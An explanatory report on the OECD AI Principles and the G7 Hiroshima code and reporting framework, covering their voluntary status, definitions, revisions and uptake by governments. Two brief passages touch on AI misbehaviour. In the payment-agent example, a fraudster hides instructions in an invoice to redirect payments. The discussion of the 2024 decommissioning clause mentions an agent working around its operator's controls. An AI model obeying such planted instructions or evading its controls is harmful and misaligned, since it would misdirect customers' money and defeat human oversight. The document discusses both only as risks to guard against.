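# Voluntary International Frameworks for Trustworthy and Advanced AI: The OECD Principles and G7 Developer Reporting

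## What are these frameworks, and why are they voluntary?

The OECD AI Principles and the Hiroshima AI Process are two linked sets of non-binding international norms for artificial intelligence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich democracies that sets policy standards, adopted the principles in 2019 and last revised them in 2024. The G7, a forum of seven large democracies and the European Union, began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in May 2023. That October it issued a code of conduct (the Hiroshima code) for organisations that develop advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' own reports on how they apply the code.

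Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning written norms that governments or companies accept without legal obligation. A soft-law text can still be long and quite specific, as parts of the Hiroshima code are.

### What the OECD and the G7 have the power to do

The OECD was established by a treaty, the Convention of 14 December 1960. Its members govern it through a Council, committees of national officials prepare the Council's texts, and a permanent staff, the Secretariat, does the daily work. Under Article 5 of the Convention, the OECD may take decisions, make recommendations to its members, and enter into agreements with states and international organisations. A Decision binds every member except those that abstain when the Council adopts it, while a Recommendation binds no members. The OECD's AI principles are part of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).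 In the notes to that text, the OECD describes Recommendations as a "political commitment" and says it expects Adherents to do their best. An Adherent is a government, or the European Union, that has formally accepted the Recommendation, whether or not it belongs to the OECD.

The Council adopted the AI principles under Article 5(b), the clause on recommendations. In theory it could have adopted a binding Decision instead, but the OECD seldom uses Decisions, and principles as general as respect for the rule of law, transparency and accountability would have been awkward as law.

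The G7 is a much less formal body, with no founding treaty, no permanent staff and no power to legislate. One member holds the presidency each year and hosts the meetings: Japan in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026. The meetings produce statements in which leaders or ministers set out what they intend to do and what they would like others to do. When the leaders of the G7 (2023) endorsed the Hiroshima code, they could only "call on" developers to commit to it. The companies had signed nothing, and a leaders' statement creates no duty for a private firm in any G7 country. To create one, a legislature or a regulator with the necessary powers would have to write the code's contents into domestic rules.

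### Three layers, 2019 to 2026

The principles form the bottom layer. They address all "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, and a second part of the Recommendation addresses governments. The next layer, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, is more detailed and has a narrower audience, listing 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In the code, the G7 wrote that it was building on the OECD principles in response to recent developments in advanced AI. It also promised to develop tools for monitoring whether organisations carry out the actions. That promise led to the third layer, the reporting framework, which is a public questionnaire about an organisation's practices in the areas the code covers.

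Governments that accept the Recommendation commit themselves politically to its contents. Under the code, governments instead ask companies to commit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2019 | The OECD Council adopts the Recommendation on AI |
| May 2023 | The G7 starts the Hiroshima AI Process after its Hiroshima summit |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 leaders welcome the code and a companion set of guiding principles |
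| 1 December 2023 | G7 digital ministers endorse the Comprehensive Policy Framework |
| 15 March 2024 | In the Trento Declaration, G7 ministers commit to monitoring voluntary use of the code |
| 9 July to 6 September 2024 | The OECD pilots a draft reporting framework |
| 7 February 2025 | The OECD launches version 1 of the reporting framework |
| 28 May 2026 | The OECD launches version 2.0 |

The Comprehensive Policy Framework of December 2023 mostly brought existing work together. The European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) lists its four parts: an analysis of the risks and opportunities of generative AI, the guiding principles, the code, and joint projects on tools and good practice. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call it the first AI policy package that the G7's democratic leaders had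 agreed on.

The Trento Declaration mattered more for what followed, because it was the basis on which the G7's digital working group asked the OECD to design a monitoring mechanism. This made practical sense, since the G7 has no staff of its own. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries tested the draft, including developers of advanced systems, start-ups, research institutions and firms that sell AI auditing. The G7 finalised the text that December.

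### Developers, deployers and "advanced" AI

A developer builds an AI model or application, and a deployer uses one in its own products or operations. For example, if one firm trains a language model, a second builds a contract-review program on it, and a bank's legal department uses the program, the first two are developers and the bank is a deployer. In version 2.0, the OECD (2026) also separated model developers from application developers, so that each of the three groups concentrates on the questions that fit its role.

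The G7 aimed its code at "the most advanced AI systems", and named foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI as examples. The OECD used a much broader definition for the reporting framework. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the first round of reports, gives the OECD's definition of an advanced AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This is almost word for word the Recommendation's definition of an AI system of any kind, and an email spam filter would meet it.

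The word "advanced" does little to limit who reports under the framework. By the end of May 2026, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report under version 2.0, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but also Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The OECD wants this breadth, and its press release presented version 2.0 as a way to reach beyond the large model developers (OECD, 2026). As a result, readers cannot tell from the list of pledges whether an organisation builds powerful models.

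### Why governments chose voluntary texts

The code's introduction gives two of the reasons, the first of which is speed. The G7 asked organisations to follow the 11 actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", so its members meant the code, at least in 2023, as an interim measure. They produced it within about five months of the Hiroshima summit. A treaty would have taken longer to negotiate, and each state would then normally have had to ratify it. Soft law is also quick to amend. When generative AI made the OECD's definition of an AI system look dated, the responsible committee approved a new one on 16 October 2023 and the Council adopted it on 8 November.

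The speed argument applies to writing the norms, but less to checking whether anyone follows them. The first version of the questionnaire meant to show this came more than fifteen months after the code.

The second reason is that the members' laws differ. The code allows jurisdictions to implement the actions in their own ways. In October 2023 the European Union was negotiating a binding AI Act, and not every other G7 member wanted a similar law. A voluntary code let all of them endorse the same 11 actions without first settling that disagreement.

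A third advantage of a voluntary framework is that it can reach beyond the membership, though the evidence for this is the design of the scheme more than any stated motive. An OECD Decision binds OECD members, whereas a Recommendation is open to anyone, and the Council expressly invited other governments to adhere to this one. The reporting framework also extends beyond the G7. Under the rules of version 1, the OECD accepted reports from organisations in any OECD member country, any Adherent to the Recommendation, or any member of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative that works with the OECD.

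### The Friends Group

The G7 also reaches countries outside its membership through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support "the spirit" of the process. Japan launched it in May 2024, alongside an OECD ministerial meeting. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* put the initial membership at more than 49 countries and regions. By March 2026 the group had 66 members, including non-OECD countries such as India, Cambodia, Brunei and Argentina. A parallel Partners Community for companies and international organisations had 38 members by then.

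Governments that join the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group take on few obligations. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications recorded in *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) that 34 of the 66 members took part in the group's Tokyo meeting that March, which the OECD and the World Bank co-hosted. The meeting produced an action plan (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026) of workshops, seminars, training courses and comparative studies, each led by volunteers. Singapore and Japan, for example, are to map the Hiroshima code against the AI guide of the Southeast Asian association ASEAN. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft lead some of the seminars and information-sharing, so companies the G7 aimed the code at are also helping to promote it. The plan does not oblige any government to legislate or to press its own companies to report.

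Joining the Friends Group also does not make a country's firms eligible for the reporting framework. Under version 1, a company in a member country qualified only if the country met one of three other criteria.

### What governments gave up

The governments gave up the power to compel in exchange for speed and reach, so no one can require a company to commit to the code, file a report, or answer a particular question candidly.

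They also did not require anyone outside the company to verify that its report is true. Instead, the company attests that the report is accurate to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, Secretariat staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD adds that publication is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

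The OECD operates a system of disclosure, and readers of the reports must do any checking of compliance themselves. Official descriptions can suggest that the scheme does more. When the G7 finished the questionnaire in December 2024, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in its *News & Updates*, described it as a mechanism for "checking the status of compliance" with the code. The G7 and the OECD also regularly speak of "monitoring".

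### The process under Canada and France

The G7 has no treaty or secretariat to guarantee continuity, so each presidency decides how much attention to give the projects it inherits. Since 2025, ministers have steadily supported the Hiroshima process, while leaders have given it rather less support.

At the Kananaskis summit in June 2025, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity. It dealt mainly with getting governments and small businesses to adopt AI and with supplying the energy it needs. In an annex, the leaders promised to raise awareness of the reporting framework. The G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks summit promises, counted 47 AI commitments in the statement. It saw a deliberate shift away from the emphasis on risk at Canada's previous summit, Charlevoix in 2018, where 21 of 24 AI commitments concerned risks.

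The G7 ministers who met in Montréal that December discussed the framework at greater length. In their declaration (G7, 2025), they credited it with reinforcing accountability through companies' "voluntary actions" and encouraged the OECD to publish guidance to help users understand the reports. That request suggests some doubt about how readable the first reports were.

The G7 digital ministers met in Paris under France's presidency on 29 May 2026, the day after version 2.0 launched. They commended the revised framework, called it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for bringing approaches to AI risk closer together, and welcomed the growth of the Friends Group (G7, 2026). They also announced talks on making different AI risk assessment frameworks easier to compare.

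Less than three weeks later, at Evian, the G7 leaders addressed the rapid advance of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, in their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks and opportunities with supervisors and technology companies, and they asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information. They did not mention the Hiroshima process. The omission is weak evidence of neglect because the statement was about the world economy, but it shows that leaders turned to other channels when frontier models worried them. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027.

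## What do the OECD AI Principles ask for?

The operative text of the Recommendation fits on about five pages. The Recommendation opens with a preamble, followed by five definitions, five principles for trustworthy AI, five recommendations to governments and a few closing instructions. The OECD Council's choice of verbs shows how much weight it put on each part. It "recommends" that Adherents promote and implement the principles, "calls on" AI actors to do the same according to their roles, and "invites" other governments to join. It "instructs" only its own Digital Policy Committee. The committee has until May 2029, five years after the latest revision, to report on how the Recommendation is working, and must report again at least every ten years after that.

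Nearly every sentence in the principles uses "should", where binding law would usually use "shall" or "must". Because the verb hardly changes, the strength of each request depends on who is asked to act and on qualifiers such as "as appropriate" or "where technically feasible".

### The definition of an AI system

The Recommendation applies only to AI systems, and the Council rewrote its definition of them in November 2023.

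| Element | 2019 wording | Wording since November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | Unchanged |
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Way of working | No description | The system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus "content" |
| Effects | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
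| Differences between systems | "varying levels of autonomy" | Varying "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

"Machine-based" rules out a purely human process, such as a clerk who scores loan applications from a checklist.

The change to the objectives probably matters most. In explaining the update, the OECD wrote that objectives may be programmed directly by developers or may be implicit. For example, developers program a self-driving car to obey traffic rules, but the objective of protecting lives is only implicit in those rules. A large language model acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of the model's answers. Under the 2019 wording, a developer could have argued that such a model was not an AI system because no human had defined its objectives.

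The clause on inference is new, and it is mainly what distinguishes AI from other software in the definition. According to the OECD, a system infers when it computes an output by passing input through one or more models. An image classifier does this when it runs the pixels of a photograph through a neural network to produce a label. The OECD counts rules as well as data among the possible inputs, which suggests that the definition covers some rule-based programs as well as machine learning. This makes the boundary with ordinary software rather unclear. The OECD acknowledged that applying the definition would involve complex technical questions, and in March 2024 it published an explanatory memorandum to help (OECD (2024)).

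Two of the other edits were clarifications. After ChatGPT, the drafters added "content" to leave no doubt that the definition covers text generators. The old definition arguably covered them already, since the OECD regards content as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. The drafters also replaced "real" with "physical" because contrasting "real" with "virtual" implied that virtual environments are not real, although an AI system can act in them and receive signals back.

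The last sentence of the definition covers how AI systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness. An adaptive system keeps changing after release, as a recommender system does when it adapts to each user. The Council set no minimum for either property, so a system with very little autonomy that never changes after release still counts. It also set no threshold for computing power, capability or risk.

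The OECD made this change before its full five-year review, partly to match its definition to the rules that the European Union and Japan were then preparing. The OECD notes that lawmakers in several jurisdictions have since borrowed the definition.

A second definition, of the AI system lifecycle, determines who counts as an AI actor. The lifecycle runs from planning and data collection through building, testing and deployment to operation and retirement. Since 2024, the building phase has explicitly included adapting an existing model to a specific task. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model is therefore clearly an AI actor, as is a firm that only operates the finished system. The OECD (2024) report to the Council before the revision described the new lifecycle wording as clearer but the same in substance.

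### The five principles for AI actors

| Principle | Who should act | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | All stakeholders | None, but also no specific action |
| 1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | AI actors | None on respecting rights; safeguards "appropriate to the context" |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | AI actors | "appropriate to the context"; explanations "where feasible and useful" |
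| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Nobody named | "unreasonable" risks; "as appropriate"; "where technically feasible" |
| 1.5 Accountability | AI actors | According to their roles, the context and the state of the art |

Principle 1.1 has the widest audience and is the least demanding. The Council addressed it to all stakeholders, including the people an AI system affects as well as those who build and run it. They should "proactively engage in responsible stewardship" of AI for the benefit of people and the planet. Taken literally, this wording gives a rejected loan applicant the same task as the bank. The Council listed examples of good outcomes, such as greater creativity, less inequality and the protection of nature, but a company could not tell from the list whether it had done enough.

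Under principle 1.2, AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights, and democratic and human-centred values throughout the AI system lifecycle. The principle does not qualify this with "as appropriate", which makes sense because many of the rights it lists are already law in the countries concerned. Of the listed items, data protection has a fairly settled legal meaning in most Adherents, but social justice has none that a product team could apply. AI actors should also address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. The Council did not explain what to do when these two aims conflict.

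The second half of principle 1.2 calls for safeguards, such as the capacity for human agency and oversight. These should also address deliberate or accidental misuse and uses that the developer did not intend. The principle again includes qualifiers: the safeguards should suit the context and match the state of the art. In its commentary, the OECD mentions human rights impact assessments, a "human in the loop", codes of ethical conduct and quality labels as possible measures. None of them is compulsory, and they differ widely in cost and effect; a quality label, for example, is a much weaker safeguard than a person who can block a decision.

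Principle 1.3 is the most detailed of the five. AI actors should "commit to transparency and responsible disclosure" and provide meaningful information for four purposes:

- to give people a general understanding of AI systems, including their capabilities and limitations;
- to make people aware that they are interacting with an AI system, including at work;
- to help those affected understand an output, through plain information about the data, factors, processes or logic behind it, "where feasible and useful";
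- to enable people whom an output harms to challenge it.

The OECD's commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, narrows this considerably. Disclosure should be in proportion to the importance of the interaction and generally does not extend to source code or proprietary datasets. The OECD also warns that to make a system's decisions understandable, a developer may have to cut the number of variables until a person can follow them, which can make the system less accurate. It adds that small companies may find the expense hard to bear. An acceptable explanation can therefore be quite modest, such as a statement of the main factors in a decision or of why two similar-looking cases came out differently.

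No sentence in principle 1.4 has a person or organisation as its subject. "AI systems" should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, and "mechanisms" should be in place to override, repair or decommission them when they risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour. Further mechanisms should support the integrity of information. To find out who should do all this, a reader has to go back to the Council's general call on AI actors or forward to principle 1.5.

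Under principle 1.4, an AI system should not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. A developer therefore cannot answer a complaint simply by pointing out that the customer used the product wrongly. The Council did not define "unreasonable". OECD's commentary, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, says that consumer protection and other existing laws already identify unreasonable safety risks, and that governments must determine how far those laws apply to AI. This is little help to a company in a country whose government has not done so.

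Under principle 1.5, AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* explains that liability generally refers to adverse legal consequences, whereas accountability can rest on an ethical or moral expectation, such as one in a code of conduct. An accountable organisation can explain its decisions and acts to prevent a bad outcome from happening again, but being accountable does not by itself oblige it to compensate anyone.

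Two practical duties follow. The first is traceability, which means keeping records of datasets, processes and decisions so that someone can later analyse what a system did and answer questions about it. These records may describe where the data came from and how the developer cleaned it, without including the data. The second is systematic risk management at every phase of the system's lifecycle, including for harmful bias and risks to human rights, labour rights and intellectual property. The OECD suggests that an organisation can demonstrate accountability by documenting its key decisions, or by conducting or allowing audits "where justified", which the organisation itself will usually judge.

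### The recommendations to governments

The second part of the Recommendation is addressed to Adherents, which should give special attention to small and medium-sized enterprises in carrying it out. Much of it is about growth. Governments should:

- consider long-term public investment in AI research, open-source tools and representative open datasets, and encourage private investment (2.1);
- foster an inclusive digital ecosystem, including data, computing infrastructure and ways to share knowledge (2.2);
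- promote a policy environment that helps trustworthy AI move from research to use, for example through controlled testing (2.3);
- equip people with AI skills and ensure a fair transition for workers, including through social protection (2.4);
- co-operate internationally on technical standards and on comparable indicators of AI development (2.5).

The verbs vary more in the recommendations to governments than in the principles. Governments should only "consider" public investment, but they should "take steps" to ensure a fair transition for workers. Under 2.3, they should review and adapt their regulatory frameworks "as appropriate", with the stated purpose of encouraging innovation and competition for trustworthy AI. The OECD Council did not ask governments to license developers, inspect their systems or penalise those who ignore the principles. A government could adopt a strict AI law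 or rely entirely on its existing laws and still be consistent with the Recommendation.

### What the 2024 revision added

In its report to the Council, the OECD found the 2019 text still "fit for purpose overall", so the changes that ministers adopted in May 2024 add to and rearrange that text. The ten headings remain, with some additions. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes five main additions to the 2019 text.

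| Subject | 2019 text | Text since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding or decommissioning unsafe systems | No safety clause on this; the lifecycle definition mentioned a possible decision to retire a system | Mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm or exhibits undesired behaviour (1.4) |
| Information integrity | Not mentioned | AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies (1.2); mechanisms should bolster information integrity "where technically feasible" (1.4) |
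| Responsible business conduct | Preamble only | AI actors should adopt it to address risks, co-operating with suppliers, users and others "as appropriate" (1.5) |
| Environment | "protecting natural environments" as an example of a good outcome | The same example, plus "environmental sustainability" as an aim (1.1) |
| Interoperability | Mainly a matter of data and technical standards (2.1, 2.5) | Governments should also co-operate, "as appropriate", to make their AI rules and policies interoperable (2.3) |

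The clause on overriding and decommissioning is the most substantial addition for AI safety. The closest equivalent in 2019 was the "capacity for human determination" in principle 1.2, which concerned human rights and did not mention stopping a system that had gone wrong. The new clause is broad because "undesired behaviour" can have any cause. It applies equally to a chatbot that insults customers and to an agent that works around its operator's controls. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD commentary on the update, however, describes the principles as addressing tangible risks such as misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios".

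The OECD's background notes differ slightly from principle 1.4 on who should be able to override a system. The notes describe the aim as letting "human interaction" override, repair or decommission it, but the clause itself omits those two words. A developer that relied on one automated system to shut down another could therefore claim to have followed principle 1.4, although it would still have to consider the human oversight in principle 1.2.

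Responsible business conduct is a term from the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. Under those guidelines, a company should look for and act on harms that it causes, contributes to, or is directly linked to through its business partners. In practice, this means an AI developer should also pay attention to its customers. The OECD published *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in 2026 to help companies apply both the guidelines and the AI principles. In one of its scenarios, a company designs software that monitors workers and flags negative remarks about their employer. It sells the software to a firm that has a reported record of unlawful union-busting and uses the software to decide whom to dismiss. The OECD (2026) concludes that the developer contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to cause it, the design lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer's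 record made the harm more likely.

The environmental addition is much less detailed. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and water, but the Council did not ask companies to measure or report either. The Council also did not say how to achieve interoperability, which here means that countries' rules can differ without conflicting.

The revision also changed the transparency principle, and in one respect weakened it. Under the 2019 text, people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome "based on plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. The new text lists more that an explanation might contain, including data sources. But the plain-language explanation is now part of the item on understanding an output, and AI actors should provide it only "where feasible and useful". The item on challenging an output still has no such condition,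 but it no longer specifies what information the person should get. The OECD presents the change as a clarification, but the new wording would be easier to satisfy for a company whose system is hard to explain.

Finally, the OECD moved traceability and risk management from principle 1.4, on safety, to principle 1.5, on accountability, which it considered a better place for them. This also took out the only two sentences in the safety principle that had AI actors as their subject.

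### Applying the principles to an AI agent

Suppose a company builds an AI agent on another firm's language model and sells it to small businesses. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, writes to suppliers about apparent errors, and pays the bills from the customer's bank account.

The payment agent is an AI system under the OECD definition because it infers from invoices and emails what to do next, and its decisions affect a virtual environment and people's money. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as partly autonomous systems that take in information about their surroundings and act there to reach particular goals, using tools where necessary. A longer OECD paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, maps the features of such systems to the elements of the OECD's existing definition. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond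 and Jego, 2026) is more critical. It compares eleven regulatory and industry frameworks, including the OECD's, with the architectures of six leading developers, and finds technical inaccuracies in every framework's definition of agentic AI. Both assessments can be right, because the 2023 definition is wide enough to include the payment agent but does not distinguish an agent that spends money from a program that sorts email.

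The company, the firm behind the language model and the small business that runs the agent are all AI actors. Each should apply the principles according to its role, but the Council did not say how to divide the work among them.

#### Transparency

Some answers are clear from the text. The company should tell its customers what the agent can do and where it tends to fail. It should also tell suppliers who receive the agent's emails that they are dealing with an AI system, because they are stakeholders even though they never bought the product. If the agent wrongly rejects an invoice, the supplier should get enough information to dispute the rejection. According to the commentary, the company generally doesn't have to disclose its source code or proprietary data.

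The details are up to the company and its customers. A notice in every email would satisfy the principle, and a line in the small business's terms of trade might. The Council did not say how often the company should measure the agent's errors, whether it should publish the error rate, or who should handle the supplier's complaint and how quickly. The company may also be unable to reconstruct why the language model rejected a particular invoice. It could then say that an explanation is not "feasible", and the text contains no procedure for testing that claim.

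#### Safety

A fraudster might hide instructions in an invoice telling the agent to pay a different account. This is foreseeable misuse, and the agent should function appropriately despite it. There should also be a way to stop the agent. The phrase "as appropriate" gives the company some room here, but it is hard to see how releasing a system with access to bank accounts and no way to stop it could be appropriate. The company should keep records that let someone trace a bad payment back to its cause.

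The Principles leave open whether the customer, the company or both should hold the off switch, and whether the agent should pause after one suspicious payment or fifty. The Council also named no tests for the company to run before release, which the Hiroshima code covers more specifically.

The hardest open question is how much risk is acceptable. If testing shows that the agent sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, and its customers together make a million payments a month, it will misdirect about 100 of them every month. The company might point out that human bookkeepers also make mistakes, perhaps more. A supplier waiting for its money might think 100 errors far too many. Both could appeal to the word "unreasonable", and the Recommendation has no number or procedure to settle the disagreement. Consumer law might supply a standard, as the OECD suggests, but the customers here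 are businesses, and many consumer protections would not cover them.

Critics say that wording like this is too vague to guide conduct, though a text that covers both spam filters and payment agents could hardly specify an error rate. In its more practical 2026 guidance, the OECD advises companies to rank risks by likelihood and severity, where severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and how reversible it is. For the payment agent, an irreversible transfer of a customer's entire balance would rank well above a duplicate payment that the supplier can refund. The OECD also suggests releasing a system gradually as evidence about its risks comes in, limiting how many outputs it can produce, and preparing a response plan that specifies what would trigger a correction.

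This gives the company a method for comparing risks, but no level of risk at which it should refuse to release the agent. The OECD calls due diligence "a standard of improvement" and does not expect a company to resolve every risk at once. It expects the company to show a credible process and to deal first with the risk it considers most significant. The closest the OECD comes to a stopping rule is that, when harm is already severe or significant harm is imminent, it considers it important to halt development and deployment responsibly until the company can sufficiently manage the risks. The guidance is voluntary, like the principles, so the company again decides whether 100 lost payments a month are severe enough.

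## What have governments done with the OECD AI Principles?

Forty-two governments accepted the Recommendation in May 2019. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the OECD's 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Growth since then has been slow. Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had adhered by the end of 2023, and Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025. China has not adhered. The OECD now gives the total as 47, but 48 is probably right, because the OECD had already counted 46 governments plus the European Union in early 2024, before Saudi Arabia joined. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) put the number of non-member adherents at ten, which also makes 48 when added to the OECD's 38 members, who now include Colombia and Costa Rica.

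Adherence requires little of a government and brings at least one concrete benefit. A country must adhere to the Recommendation to join the Global Partnership on AI, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. It must also show a "proactive role" in responsible AI and pay €20,000 a year. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026.

The principles reached more governments through the G20, a forum of large economies that includes China, India, Indonesia and Russia. In June 2019, G20 ministers meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, annexed to their statement a set of AI principles taken from the OECD text. They "supported" the five principles for AI actors but only "took note" of the five recommendations to governments. China and Russia thus accepted language on transparency and human rights while promising almost nothing about their own AI policy. The G20 leaders then "welcomed"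 the principles at their summit in Osaka. The OECD used the same word in its notes to the Recommendation, but in its 2024 report to the Council it wrote that the leaders "endorsed" the principles, which is a stronger term.

### The definition in law

The Recommendation has most clearly influenced law through its definition of an AI system. The US Congress copied the 2019 wording almost unchanged into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, both from 2024, follow the 2023 wording. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU.

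| Element | OECD | EU AI Act, Article 3 | Council of Europe convention, Article 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "explicit or implicit" | Same | Same |
| Way of working | Infers from input how to generate outputs | Same | Same |
| Effect on environments | "can influence" | "can influence" | "may influence" |
| Autonomy | A separate sentence notes that systems vary | The system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | As in the OECD text |
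| Adaptiveness | A separate sentence notes that systems vary | The system "may exhibit" it | As in the OECD text |

The Council of Europe's definition of an AI system stays closest to the OECD's. The explanatory report names the OECD's revised definition as the source and gives international harmonisation as one reason for using it.

The EU's change affects which systems the law covers. Legislators moved autonomy into the definition and explained it in recital 12 of the Act as some degree of independence from human involvement. In the same recital, they excluded systems that only execute "rules defined solely by natural persons". A benefits calculator that applies a formula written by officials is therefore probably outside the Act, but its status under the broader OECD definition is less clear.

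The EU and the OECD also borrowed from each other's definitions of an AI system. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, took the phrase "human-defined objectives" from the OECD. The draft also listed "content" among an AI system's outputs, more than two years before the OECD added the word. The OECD did so in 2023, when it rewrote its definition partly to match the EU's plans.

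When the OECD revises its definition, laws that copied the earlier version do not change automatically. The American statute kept its reference to human-defined objectives after the 2023 revision, so two laws can both use "the OECD definition" and still differ.

### How the OECD tracks governments

For its 2024 report to the Council, the OECD relied mainly on a survey it has run since 2020. Twice a year it invites national contact points in 70 jurisdictions to enter their AI policies in a database, with details such as budgets and target groups. It also sent a questionnaire to the delegates on its AI working party in December 2023. Governments therefore described their own performance, and the OECD's account of its method includes no step for checking whether the policies worked.

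By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives, of which the Adherents and the EU had reported 850. Of the 46 Adherents, 41 had a national AI strategy and three were preparing one. The OECD concluded that governments were implementing the Recommendation, but found that their efforts to monitor AI's effect on the labour market "appear limited to date".

The counts are a poor measure of effort, because the examples in the report range from the EU AI Act to AI ethics textbooks for Korean schools. Some of the questionnaire results are also based on very few responses. The OECD wrote that most Adherents saw cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks of advanced AI, but the chart supporting this claim is based on seven responses. A similar chart on opportunities is based on 17.

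The more informative answers were about difficulties. Some governments said the principles were so high-level and wide-ranging that they were hard to turn into practical measures. Others lacked technical knowledge or money. Several wanted the OECD to translate the principles into technical standards and certification, and some asked for benchmarking of national progress.

The OECD.AI Index, which the OECD (2026) published in February 2026, partly meets that last request. It has one component for each of the five recommendations to governments. To calculate it, the OECD fills gaps in the data for 28 indicators with estimates, converts the indicators to a common scale, weights them and adds them up. Scores run from 0 to 1 and show how a country compares with others. The OECD cautions that the Index is neither a ranking nor an absolute measure of implementation.

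The first edition covers 2023 and 2024. НРАТ's *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary from Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, reports large differences between countries and between components. Slovenia, for example, scores below the OECD average, according to Russo, Mollins and Rispal in an OECD study of the country's economy. It does well on digital infrastructure, with a high share of fibre-optic cable and a national supercomputer, but has very low scores for AI patents, domestic AI models and venture capital. These scores mostly reflect the economy. A government can influence venture capital only slowly and indirectly, so a small country with careful AI policies could still score badly.

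The Index has two larger gaps. It covers only OECD members, so Brazil, Egypt and the other non-member Adherents have no score. It also leaves out the five principles for AI actors, so a country where companies ignored transparency and accountability could still score well.

National auditors have examined some of the same issues more independently. Between May 2024 and December 2025, 12 European and Israeli audit offices compared their countries' preparations for AI, using more than 92 common questions. SAI Israel, the state audit office that led the work, reported that readiness was "still uneven" and that progress stalled where strategy, funding, skills and controls advanced separately. The auditors were not testing compliance with the OECD principles, but their findings suggest that counting national strategies can overstate progress.

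### What happens to a government that does little?

The Recommendation sets no penalty for Adherents that fail to implement it, and it contains no complaints procedure and no way to expel them. According to the OECD's 2024 figures, two of the 46 Adherents neither had a national AI strategy nor were preparing one, and both remained Adherents.

Governments can also reverse their progress. In 2024, the OECD listed Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and President Biden's executive order on AI as signs of progress. In January 2025, the Canadian bill died when the parliamentary session ended, and President Trump revoked the order. Both countries remain Adherents. Neither clearly broke a commitment, because the Recommendation does not call for an AI law.

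The remaining pressure on governments is reputational. OECD committees meet regularly, and officials may find it embarrassing to have nothing to report. Outside groups add some pressure. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, an annual comparison of national AI policies by the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, includes endorsement of the OECD principles among its criteria, but a government can meet that criterion by signing. The Global Partnership on AI can apply slightly more pressure, since new members must show an active role and then "sustain" it.

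### Borrowing and resemblance

The OECD presents the spread of AI strategies as evidence that governments are carrying out the Recommendation. This is doubtful for strategies published before the principles existed, such as Canada's in 2017 and France's and Germany's in 2018.

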